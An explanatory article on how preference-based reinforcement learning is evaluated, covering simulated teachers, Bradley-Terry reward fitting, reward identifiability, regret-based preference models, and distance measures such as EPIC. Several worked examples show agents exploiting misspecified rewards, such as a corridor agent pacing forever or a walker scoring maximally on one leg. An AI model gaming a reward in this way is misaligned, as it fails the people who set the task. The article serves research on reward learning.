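# Reward recovery and feedback efficiency: how preference-based reinforcement learning is evaluated

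## How an agent learns from comparisons, and what there is to evaluate

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) methods train an agent from comparisons between behaviours instead of a programmed reward. A teacher, either a person or a program, picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour. The method fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise that reward. Researchers had worked on the idea for several years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, simulated robots and Atari games.

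Learning from comparisons is appealing because good reward functions are hard to write. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes the usual practice as informal trial and error, in which an engineer adjusts the formula until the agent behaves acceptably. Even then, the formula may reward the wrong thing. But someone who could not write a formula for a good backflip can often tell which of two attempts was better.

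### A walker and its reward

A standard test case is a simulated walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. It is part of the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated bodies and tasks for comparing learning algorithms.

At each time step the walker is in a *state* described by 18 numbers. The agent reads 24 measurements from which it can recover that state. It then chooses an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the body. The rule that turns states into actions is its *policy*, in practice a neural network. The *reward* is a single number for each step. In the walking task it lies between 0 and 1 and combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed.

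The *return* adds these rewards up over time. Training algorithms usually weight later rewards less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a walker that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 100. Evaluators normally drop the discount, so they score the agent on a slightly different sum from the one it was trained to maximize. Tassa and colleagues, for example, fix episodes at 1,000 steps and add up the raw rewards, which gives scores from 0 to 1,000.

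In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward from the environment after every step. In PbRL, the agent still sees states and chooses actions, but the environment gives it no reward, so it can learn what it should be doing only from the teacher's answers.

### The training loop

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained this same walker with *PEBBLE*, a PbRL method that later work often uses as a baseline. Their settings provide some concrete sizes for the loop.

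The agent acts first, but its initial policy is random, and a teacher can hardly judge between two clips of random movement. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps in which the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited. After that, the agent acts for about 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, between feedback sessions, and the program stores everything the agent does.

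The program draws pairs of *segments* from this store, each 50 consecutive steps long. Each pair becomes a *query* asking which segment is better. A session on the walker has 140 queries, so ten sessions use up a budget of 1,400. The program can pick pairs at random or look for informative ones. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward networks on different resamplings of the answers, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and queried those for which the networks' predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than random choice.

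The teacher then compares the two clips. For a similar walker, Christiano and colleagues told their paid raters to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by the height of the centre. Raters could also choose "tie" or "can't tell". The program recorded a choice as the label (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5), and it discarded the "can't tell" answers. As Kharyal and colleagues point out, a plain choice gives only one bit of information, which doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both clips were poor.

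The program now fits a reward network to all the answers so far, as the next subsection explains, and the agent trains on the network's output in place of the missing reward. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm will work, but the reward changes every time new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that tolerate a changing reward but need a lot of new experience. PEBBLE reuses old experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the network changes.

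The loop then starts again, because an improving agent reaches states that no earlier answer covered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A learned reward can be accurate on behaviour the teacher has seen but badly wrong on behaviour that differs only slightly. Recent methods change parts of the loop but keep its overall structure. For instance, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent plan towards behaviour that has a high predicted reward and about which its learned models are still uncertain.

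### From a choice to a reward

A choice concerns a whole segment, whereas the agent needs a reward for every step. The link between them is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards over one segment. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the partial return that it gives to a segment σ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

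$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Suppose the network gives the two segments partial returns of 3 and 2. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, so the probability for segment 1 is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns, which is 1 here. In chess, the odds of a win are likewise calculated from the gap between the two players' Elo scores.

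The program adjusts the network to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer with the label (μ₁, μ₂) is

$$-\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

The loss in the example is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the teacher picks segment 1, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the teacher picks segment 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in partial return is $\hat P - \mu_1$, which is −0.27 for the first choice and +0.73 for the second. An answer that contradicts the network's prediction here therefore gives a slope nearly three times as steep as one that agrees. A tie moves the two partial returns closer together.

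A single answer doesn't show which of the 50 steps made a segment better, so the network has to infer this from many comparisons in which similar states appear alongside different ones. Single-step segments would avoid the problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would then have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result. Separately, they found that raters needed a while just to understand a short clip, while for longer clips the time raters took grew roughly in proportion to length. They therefore aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. The formula also has no discount, which amounts to assuming that the teacher doesn't care when in the clip the good moments come.

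Some features of the reward do not affect the answers. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes the partial returns in the example to 53 and 52 but leaves the probability at 0.73. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the output of the network to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on it. Scale does affect the probability: doubling every original reward gives partial returns of 6 and 4 and raises the probability to 0.88, although the order of the two segments stays the same.

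Christiano and colleagues also build a 10% chance of a random response into the fitting procedure, because real raters occasionally make mistakes however obvious the answer is. The prediction of 0.73 becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71, and no prediction can go above 0.95.

### Hiding a known reward

When a person answers the queries, an evaluator can't look up the reward function behind the answers to check whether the learning worked. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for using a simulated teacher in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL, and add as another reason that testing every candidate algorithm on people is slow.

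The way round it is to start from a task whose reward is already known, such as the walker. The evaluator hides that reward from the agent and lets a program answer the queries from it. The hidden function is then, by construction, the *true reward*, the one behind the teacher's choices. In its simplest form the simulated teacher makes no errors:

$$\text{prefer } \sigma^1 \text{ whenever } \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)$$

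Here r is the true reward. When two segments tie exactly, the program of Christiano and colleagues reports indifference, while the basic formula in B-Pref counts the second as preferred.

On the walker, the true partial return of a 50-step segment lies between 0 and 50. If two segments are worth 41.2 and 40.9, the error-free teacher picks the first every time. A person would probably call it a tie, and the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true rewards, gives the first segment a probability of only 0.57. The usual experiment therefore fits a model that expects inconsistent answers to a teacher that is always consistent. When every answer goes the same way, the loss keeps falling as the learned gap widens, so no finite gap is best and something else has to limit it. PEBBLE restricts the network's output for each step to between −1 and 1, while Christiano and colleagues penalise large network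 weights. These limits affect the size of the learned reward, so it is a poor guide to the size of the true one. Because few people are as consistent as the error-free teacher, B-Pref adds teachers that make various errors.

Besides answering queries with the true reward, the evaluator can use it to score the trained agent. The score is the *true return*, which is the total true reward that the agent collects in an episode, averaged over episodes. The evaluator can also train a second agent directly on the true reward for comparison, and dividing the first agent's score by the second's gives a normalised return. With 1,400 answers from the error-free teacher, the PEBBLE walker performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward with the same underlying algorithm. An agent trained on comparisons can even score higher than one trained on the true reward. Across eight simulated robotics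 tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 1,400 simulated answers produced slightly better agents than the true reward did, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads up to a high reward.

The design works only if the reward stays hidden, and it can leak. In many simulated tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn that falling matters before a teacher has answered any questions. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty inside the hidden reward, and blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' rewards, because a human viewer cannot see such forces in a clip. Episodes of the Control Suite walker always run for the full 1,000 steps, so early endings cannot leak information about its reward.

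The field still runs its experiments this way. Nabail and colleagues simulate the teacher from the environment's reward, and in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) the same unobservable reward generates the preference labels and later scores the agent. Some papers also test with human teachers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human ones.

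The reward function is "true" only in the sense that it generated the answers, and it may not capture what people want from a walker. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, and that 200 answers from a human teacher produced a walker that used both. For goals with no programmed reward, Christiano and colleagues described the goal in words and showed videos of the result. Their simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, in less than an hour of human time, but they had no numerical score for how well it did them.

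### Three questions for the evaluator

Christiano and colleagues say informally that the agent should "produce trajectories which are preferred by the human", and do so "while making as few queries as possible". A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. An evaluator can examine the agent's behaviour, the number of queries it used, and the reward it learned from them. The stated aim covers only the first two, but the learned reward can be inspected separately.

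Comparisons cannot distinguish between some reward functions, as Nabail and colleagues note, so a learned reward cannot be judged simply by whether its values match those of the true reward. Kharyal and colleagues write that the evaluation of rewards is "not well defined in the literature". The evidence in B-Pref is a graph of the walker's learned and true rewards over time, which Lee and colleagues judge by eye to be reasonably well aligned, apart from their scale. The graph covers only behaviour that the trained policy produces.

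When the true reward is hidden from the agent, evaluators can still use the true return to measure directly how well the agent does. For the walker, this is a number out of 1,000.

Human raters in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At that pace, a person would have needed between 70 minutes and two hours to give the 1,400 answers used to train the PEBBLE walker. A simulated teacher gave those answers instantly. Most published experiments also use simulated teachers, so they have to use the number of queries as a proxy for the time a person would have spent.

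## When two reward functions count as the same

An evaluator who has both the true reward and the learned one still has to decide what counts as a match. Imagine a corridor with an exit at one end. At each step the agent moves one cell towards the exit or one cell away from it, and every step has a reward of −1 until the agent leaves and the episode ends. From five cells away, the best it can do is walk straight out, for a return of −5. A learned reward can agree with this true reward in four senses:

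- It gives every step the same number.
- It puts segments of equal length in the same order by partial return.
- It puts policies in the same order by expected return.
- It has the same optimal policies.

If two reward functions assign the same numbers, they also meet the other criteria on the list. If they order policies the same way, they have the same optimal policies, because those are the ones at the top. But two rewards can share an optimal policy and still order the others differently. For example, if three policies earn 10, 5 and 1 under the true reward but 10, 1 and 5 under the learned one, both rewards put the first policy on top but reverse the other two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering, because training often stops short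 of the optimum.

Agreement on the ordering of segments neither guarantees nor follows from either of the two kinds of agreement about policies. This is a problem because the teacher's answers are about segments, while the evaluator mostly cares about policies.

Subtracting one reward function from the other is also a poor way to tell whether they are equivalent, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the same reward is instead multiplied by 0.001 and by −0.001, the two results are nearly equal, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

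### Adding a constant

As the Bradley-Terry example showed, adding a constant c to the reward of every step does not affect the teacher's choices between segments of equal length. It raises the partial return of every n-step segment by cn, so these comparisons cannot reveal c.

Whether c matters depends on the task. An episode of the Control Suite walker always lasts 1,000 steps, so the constant adds 1,000c to every policy's score and doesn't change their ranking. In the corridor, a shift of +2 changes the reward for each step from −1 to +1. An agent five cells from the exit now earns 5 by walking out and 100 by pacing for 100 steps, so without a discount it has no reason to leave. With γ = 0.99, pacing forever returns 100 and walking out only about 4.9, so the agent still stays.

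Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the same example on a grid in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their own grid worlds, learning from partial returns performed "catastrophically poorly" until they worked around the problem. They suspect this problem partly explains why researchers so often give every episode a fixed length.

Another remedy is to let the episode continue after the exit in a final state where the reward is always 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) includes such steps in its segments. If the agent leaves after the first step of one three-step segment and stays in the corridor throughout another, the true partial returns are −1 and −3, while the shifted reward gives +1 and +3. The two rewards now rank the segments in opposite orders, so a single answer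 can distinguish them.

### Changing the scale

Doubling every reward doubles every partial return and changes no ordering, whether of segments or of policies. An error-free teacher therefore gives no information about scale. A teacher who makes Bradley-Terry errors does, provided that the learner knows how strongly the errors depend on the gap. Write β for that strength and R(σ) for the partial return of a segment:

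$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

If the teacher picks segment 1 73% of the time over many repetitions, β times the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap is therefore about 1 if β = 1 and about 2 if β = 0.5. The usual loss fixes the scale by convention, setting β to 1.

The overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them can, and these can also be inferred from the teacher's error rates. Knox and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. An error-free teacher who compares the outcomes ranks the win first, the safe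 result second and the loss last in both cases, even though the optimal action differs.

A teacher with Bradley-Terry errors would in principle reveal the difference. With β = 1, the teacher would wrongly prefer the safe result to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. No real experiment could measure errors that rare. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the teacher would choose the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference that a few thousand answers could measure.

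The same problem can arise in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can end an episode immediately for a reward of −4, or take a two-step route with a reward of −1 per step. The route is better, with a total of −2. If each step of the route gives −3 instead, the total is −6 and ending immediately is better. Error-free comparisons of single steps give the same results in both cases, because ending immediately is always the worst single step. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any fixed segment length.

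### Potential shaping

Engineers often add hints to a reward to make it easier to learn from, and a careless hint can change the task. If the corridor agent received a bonus of 3 for each step towards the exit, with no matching deduction for steps away, it could earn 2 − 1 = 1 on every pair of steps by pacing back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and set it to zero in states where the episode ends. For a step from state s to state s′, the new reward is

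$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change that preserves optimal policies in every task. Any other change may produce suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the task.

To see what shaping does to a segment, set γ to 1 and add up the steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

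$$R'(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a complete episode, the end potential is zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But a segment usually ends before the episode does, so its end potential stays in the sum.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of cells to the exit. Under the shaped reward, a step from cell 5 to cell 4 earns −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and a step from cell 5 to cell 6 earns −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. Suppose two segments start at cell 5, and one ends at cell 3 and the other at cell 7. Under the original reward, both have a partial return of −2, so the teacher is indifferent. Under the shaped reward, their partial returns are 0 and −4, so an error-free teacher always picks the first. The teacher can therefore answer differently under two rewards that rank all policies identically.

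In tasks that never end, a constant shift is a case of shaping. With γ = 0.99, a potential of −200 in every state adds 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2 to each step. In the corridor, however, the potential at the exit has to be zero, so shaping would add 200 to the step through the exit. The constant shift adds only 2 to that step, which is why it keeps the agent inside.

When an action has a random outcome, one can also move reward between its possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. In the gamble, replacing 11 and −10 with 1 and 0 keeps the average at 0.5 and affects no policy. Skalse and colleagues named this *S′-redistribution*. A later theorem, which Skalse and Abate restate, shows that in tasks with finitely many states, two rewards order the policies identically if and only if potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. Evaluators have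 designed distance measures such as EPIC and STARC to avoid the weakness of plain subtraction.

### What comparisons can identify

Skalse and colleagues asked what would remain unknown about the true reward after an unlimited number of answers. They assumed the environment has finitely many states and actions, the discount is known, and the teacher follows the stated model exactly. The table gives some of their results.

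| What the teacher compares | Teacher's errors | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of every length | Bradley-Terry, known β | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Bradley-Terry, known β | Shaping with one potential for all start states, and the rewards of steps that the agent cannot reach |
| Segments of every length | None | Scale and the rewards of impossible steps, and in some tasks any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zeros at zero |

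The first result recovers the actual numbers because the teacher can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. This comparison fixes the constant, but it isn't available when both segments in a query have the same length. The result also requires the teacher to answer every query many times, so that the learner can find the exact probability of each answer. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the teacher's errors, and that human data are unlikely to fit any such model perfectly.

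For an agent that stays in the same environment, the first two kinds of answer are enough to compute an optimal policy, but error-free comparisons of segments are not enough in some tasks. A perfect teacher, such as the simplest simulated teacher in B-Pref, can therefore be less informative than one who makes mistakes in a known pattern.

Theoretical work often assigns a reward to a whole trajectory instead of to each step. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, note that comparisons then determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Every trajectory gets this constant once, regardless of length, so it gives an agent no incentive to prolong an episode. Shi and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of the predicted probability of each choice, which the constant does not affect.

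### Partial return or regret

So far the teacher has judged segments by partial return, but Knox and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that people don't. Their opening example resembles the two corridor segments. One segment approaches the goal and the other moves away from it, and both have a partial return of −2. They expect most readers to prefer the first. In another example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash.

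They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how much its actions reduce the best return still achievable. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

In the corridor, V* is minus the number of cells to the exit. The segment from cell 5 to cell 3 has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the segment from cell 5 to cell 7 has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With this difference, the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.98 that the first segment is preferred, whereas partial return gives 0.5.

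If outcomes are random, the model leaves luck out. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *optimal advantage* of the action is

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and the regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages. In the gamble with a win of 11, a teacher who follows this model is indifferent between winning and losing, because both came from the right decision to gamble, and prefers either to playing safe. With a win of 9, the teacher prefers playing safe to both. The teacher's answers now show which action is optimal, even if the teacher never makes an error.

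Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Segments containing only optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have positive regret, so unlimited comparisons reveal which segments are optimal and therefore which policies are. The proof does not require errors in the comparisons, episodes of fixed length, or a known discount. Comparisons of single steps by partial return, by contrast, carry no information about the discount.

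Preferences based on regret also fail to distinguish some reward functions. Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the optimal advantage unchanged, so choices based on it cannot reveal whether either has been applied. This is harmless while the environment stays the same. But they also prove that if the environment changes, a reward learned from such choices could be practically anything wherever actions have different outcomes than before, at least when the reward may depend on the resulting state.

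Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. The task was to steer a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties for each move. The workers learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving before they compared segments. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

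On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, so they gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither fits closely. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in V* over a segment also influenced choices, which partial return alone cannot explain.

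With about 180 answers or more, the regret and partial-return models both always led to near-optimal driving, but with between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers included some of the data only to help the partial-return learner, which did worse than random driving without it. The test covers one small task with predictable outcomes, and the raters knew the true reward. However, the researchers made the best route hard to see from most positions, which works against the regret model because it assumes people recognise optimal behaviour.

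### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Most PbRL methods assume that people choose between segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a method learns if people choose by regret instead. The method fits a function of single steps whose sum over a segment explains the choices. Under the regret model, that function is the optimal advantage, A*. The method therefore learns an approximation to A*, which the agent then maximises as if it were a reward.

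In the corridor, A* is 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away. Shaping produced the same numbers above because the potential was V*. If the program learns A* exactly, the optimal policies stay the same. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a lower one, so an agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead. Training on this function should be easier than training on the true reward, which is −1 for every step in either direction. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in 100 grid worlds, where an agent learned faster from a function fitted to 100,000 error-free, regret-based answers than from the true reward.

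They suggest this may be why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice. This explanation cannot account for why some of the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues did better on a learned reward than on the true one, because the simulated teacher in those experiments chose by partial return.

The approximation can fail because equal-length comparisons do not determine the constant added to the advantages. In the corridor, adding 1.5 makes a step towards the exit earn 1.5 and a step away earn −0.5. Each round trip then earns 1, so an agent that maximises the sum paces back and forth forever, while an agent that takes the highest-valued action in each state still walks out. In general, a reward-maximising agent without a discount avoids ending the episode if some loop back to the same state has a positive total, and seeks the end if every loop has a negative total.

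Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, where it should be for an advantage, but not all the way. They still warn that, even with the added steps, the mistake frequently introduces an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the task.

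Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to the fine-tuning of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The developers fitted a function to choices between single responses and trained the model to maximise it for each response, ignoring later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the function is a reward, but an advantage already takes them into account.

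### Objections to the regret model

The regret model assumes that the teacher knows how well an optimal agent could do from each state. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. It proposes a model between partial return and regret that keeps an estimate of future value but could require much less of this knowledge, some of which people might pick up from watching the segments. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is weaker where the teacher has little expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked.

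Another objection is that the learner's model of the teacher may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers a teacher who judges by the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the teacher's own estimate of the reward that will follow the last state. If that estimate is always zero, the bootstrapped return equals the partial return, so a learner built for bootstrapped returns can also handle a teacher who uses partial returns. A learner that assumes the teacher compares advantages can misread such a teacher. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 10 on the next step. A teacher who compares single steps by partial return prefers the first, and the learner that assumes advantages will conclude that the first action is better.

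*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still supports regret, and argues that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining where it will lead and comparing it with the best alternative. Bootstrapped return can also represent people looking ahead, so an experiment that shows only that they do so cannot distinguish it from regret.

For some queries, it makes no difference whether preferences are modeled by partial return or by regret. If two segments start in the same state, V*(s₀) cancels when their regrets are subtracted, and if both run to the end of the episode, V*(sₙ) is zero. When outcomes are predictable, only the partial returns remain, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes in a study of training people to follow a chosen model. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate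 Reward Hacking* (2025), a simulated teacher labels whole trajectories by regret. Whole trajectories have many more steps than short segments, so the learner has more to sort through to find which steps made the difference.

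## Measuring the distance between the learned and the true reward

A reward network fitted to a limited number of answers will almost never be exactly equivalent to the true reward, so evaluators need to measure how far apart the two are. The measure should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as scale and potential shaping.

### Comparing weights

The comparison looks easiest when both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Researchers in human-robot interaction often describe a robot's trajectory T by a few numbers φ₁(T), …, φₙ(T), such as its length, and write its reward as

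$$R(T) = w_1 \phi_1(T) + \dots + w_n \phi_n(T)$$

They choose the features in advance, so the robot only has to learn the weights. To compare the learned weights w′ with the true weights w, they use either *cosine alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or the *squared weight error*:

$$\alpha = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w' \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^2$$

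Unlike the weight error, alignment does not depend on the scale of the weights. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the learned ones are (1, 1), the robot behaves perfectly and the alignment is 1, but the weight error is 0.25.

Neither measure accounts for what the robot does with the weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are made up of straight lines and circular arcs. The robot can choose the radius of the arcs within limits. The two features are the length of the path and its total squared jerk, which represents discomfort. Both lower the reward.

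The true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). Each estimate has a dot product of 0.5 with the true weights. The true weight vector has length 0.707 and each estimate has length 0.721, so the alignment is 0.5 / (0.707 × 0.721), or 0.98, for both. The robot plans the best path for each estimate, and the evaluator scores that path with the true weights. Because the rewards are negative, the *relative reward* is the best achievable reward divided by the path's reward.

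| Weights | Alignment | Weight error | Reward, task 1 | Relative reward, task 1 | Reward, task 2 | Relative reward, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | −5.92 | 0.99 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.01 | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora report 0.98 for A on task 1, where the rounded rewards give 0.99. They also report 0.1 for B on task 2 and a weight error of 0.01 for the true weights. These last two values must be misprints, because in each case the two things compared are identical.

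Estimates A and B score equally well on alignment and weight error, yet A does clearly better on task 1. Scoring the robot's behaviour reveals this difference, but B scores higher than A on task 2, which differs only in where the goal is. An evaluator who tested the robot on only one task would therefore pick the wrong estimate for the other.

The paper proves that there is no limit on how much true reward the robot may lose when the alignment is even slightly below 1. It also proves that the relative reward can come arbitrarily close to 0 on some test tasks, even if it is almost perfect in training.

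A reward estimate can have high alignment with the true reward and still lead to a large loss. Suppose a robot can choose between a trajectory with features (0, 0) and one with features (−7, 5). Under estimate A, the second is worth −2.8 + 3 = 0.2, so the robot picks it, but the trajectory's true value is −3.5 + 2.5 = −1. If the features are (−7,000, 5,000) instead, the robot makes the same choice and loses 1,000. The alignment is 0.98 in both cases.

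In practice, an error in the weights causes a loss only if it changes the robot's plan. Many different weights can produce the same path around an obstacle, until a slightly higher weight on length sends the robot round the other side. Even a small error can therefore cause a large loss if the weights are near such a switch.

To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated 1,000 combinations of a simulated user and a task in each of three domains: a Dubins car among people, a driving simulation and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random weight vectors at a time, used some as the users' true weights, and treated every vector as a possible estimate. The correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged 0.41 for the car and 0.45 for both driving and the arm. In individual combinations, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some of the Dubins tasks, estimates with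 an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised reward. In easy tasks, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal.

Relative reward on one task also predicted relative reward on another only weakly for the car and for driving, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.48, compared with 0.80 for the arm. These experiments used random vectors and involved no reward learning. Random vectors differ more from the true weights than a good learner's estimates would, so the averages may not hold for learned weights. However, the Dubins example shows that the problem remains even at an alignment of 0.98.

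Alignment also depends on the units of the features. If the first Dubins feature is in centimetres instead of metres, its weight has to be a hundred times smaller to describe the same preferences. The true weights become (0.005, 0.5), and the alignment of both A and B rises above 0.9999 although the robot drives exactly as before.

### EPIC: comparing rewards step by step

Two neural networks can compute the same reward with entirely different weights, so comparing their weights doesn't show how much their rewards differ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compare the outputs instead in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares the rewards that two functions assign to the same *transitions*, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. They believe EPIC is the first method to evaluate a reward function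 quantitatively without training an agent on it.

EPIC begins by removing potential shaping. It converts each reward R into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for independent random draws from a distribution of states and a distribution of actions, both chosen by the evaluator. The term R(s, A, S′) is the average reward for leaving s towards a random state. Shaping with a high potential at s lowers the reward of every step out of s, and therefore lowers this average too, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. The term with s′ does the same for the state where the step ends, and the last term removes a constant.

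EPIC then correlates the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and turns the correlation ρ into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean, so EPIC also measures a kind of alignment, but between the rewards themselves.

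An example environment has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent can move to either state at every step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for entering state 1 and 0 for entering state 0. Shaping this reward with a potential Φ that is 0 in state 0 and 4 in state 1 adds 0.5 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. A step from 0 to 1 then earns 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

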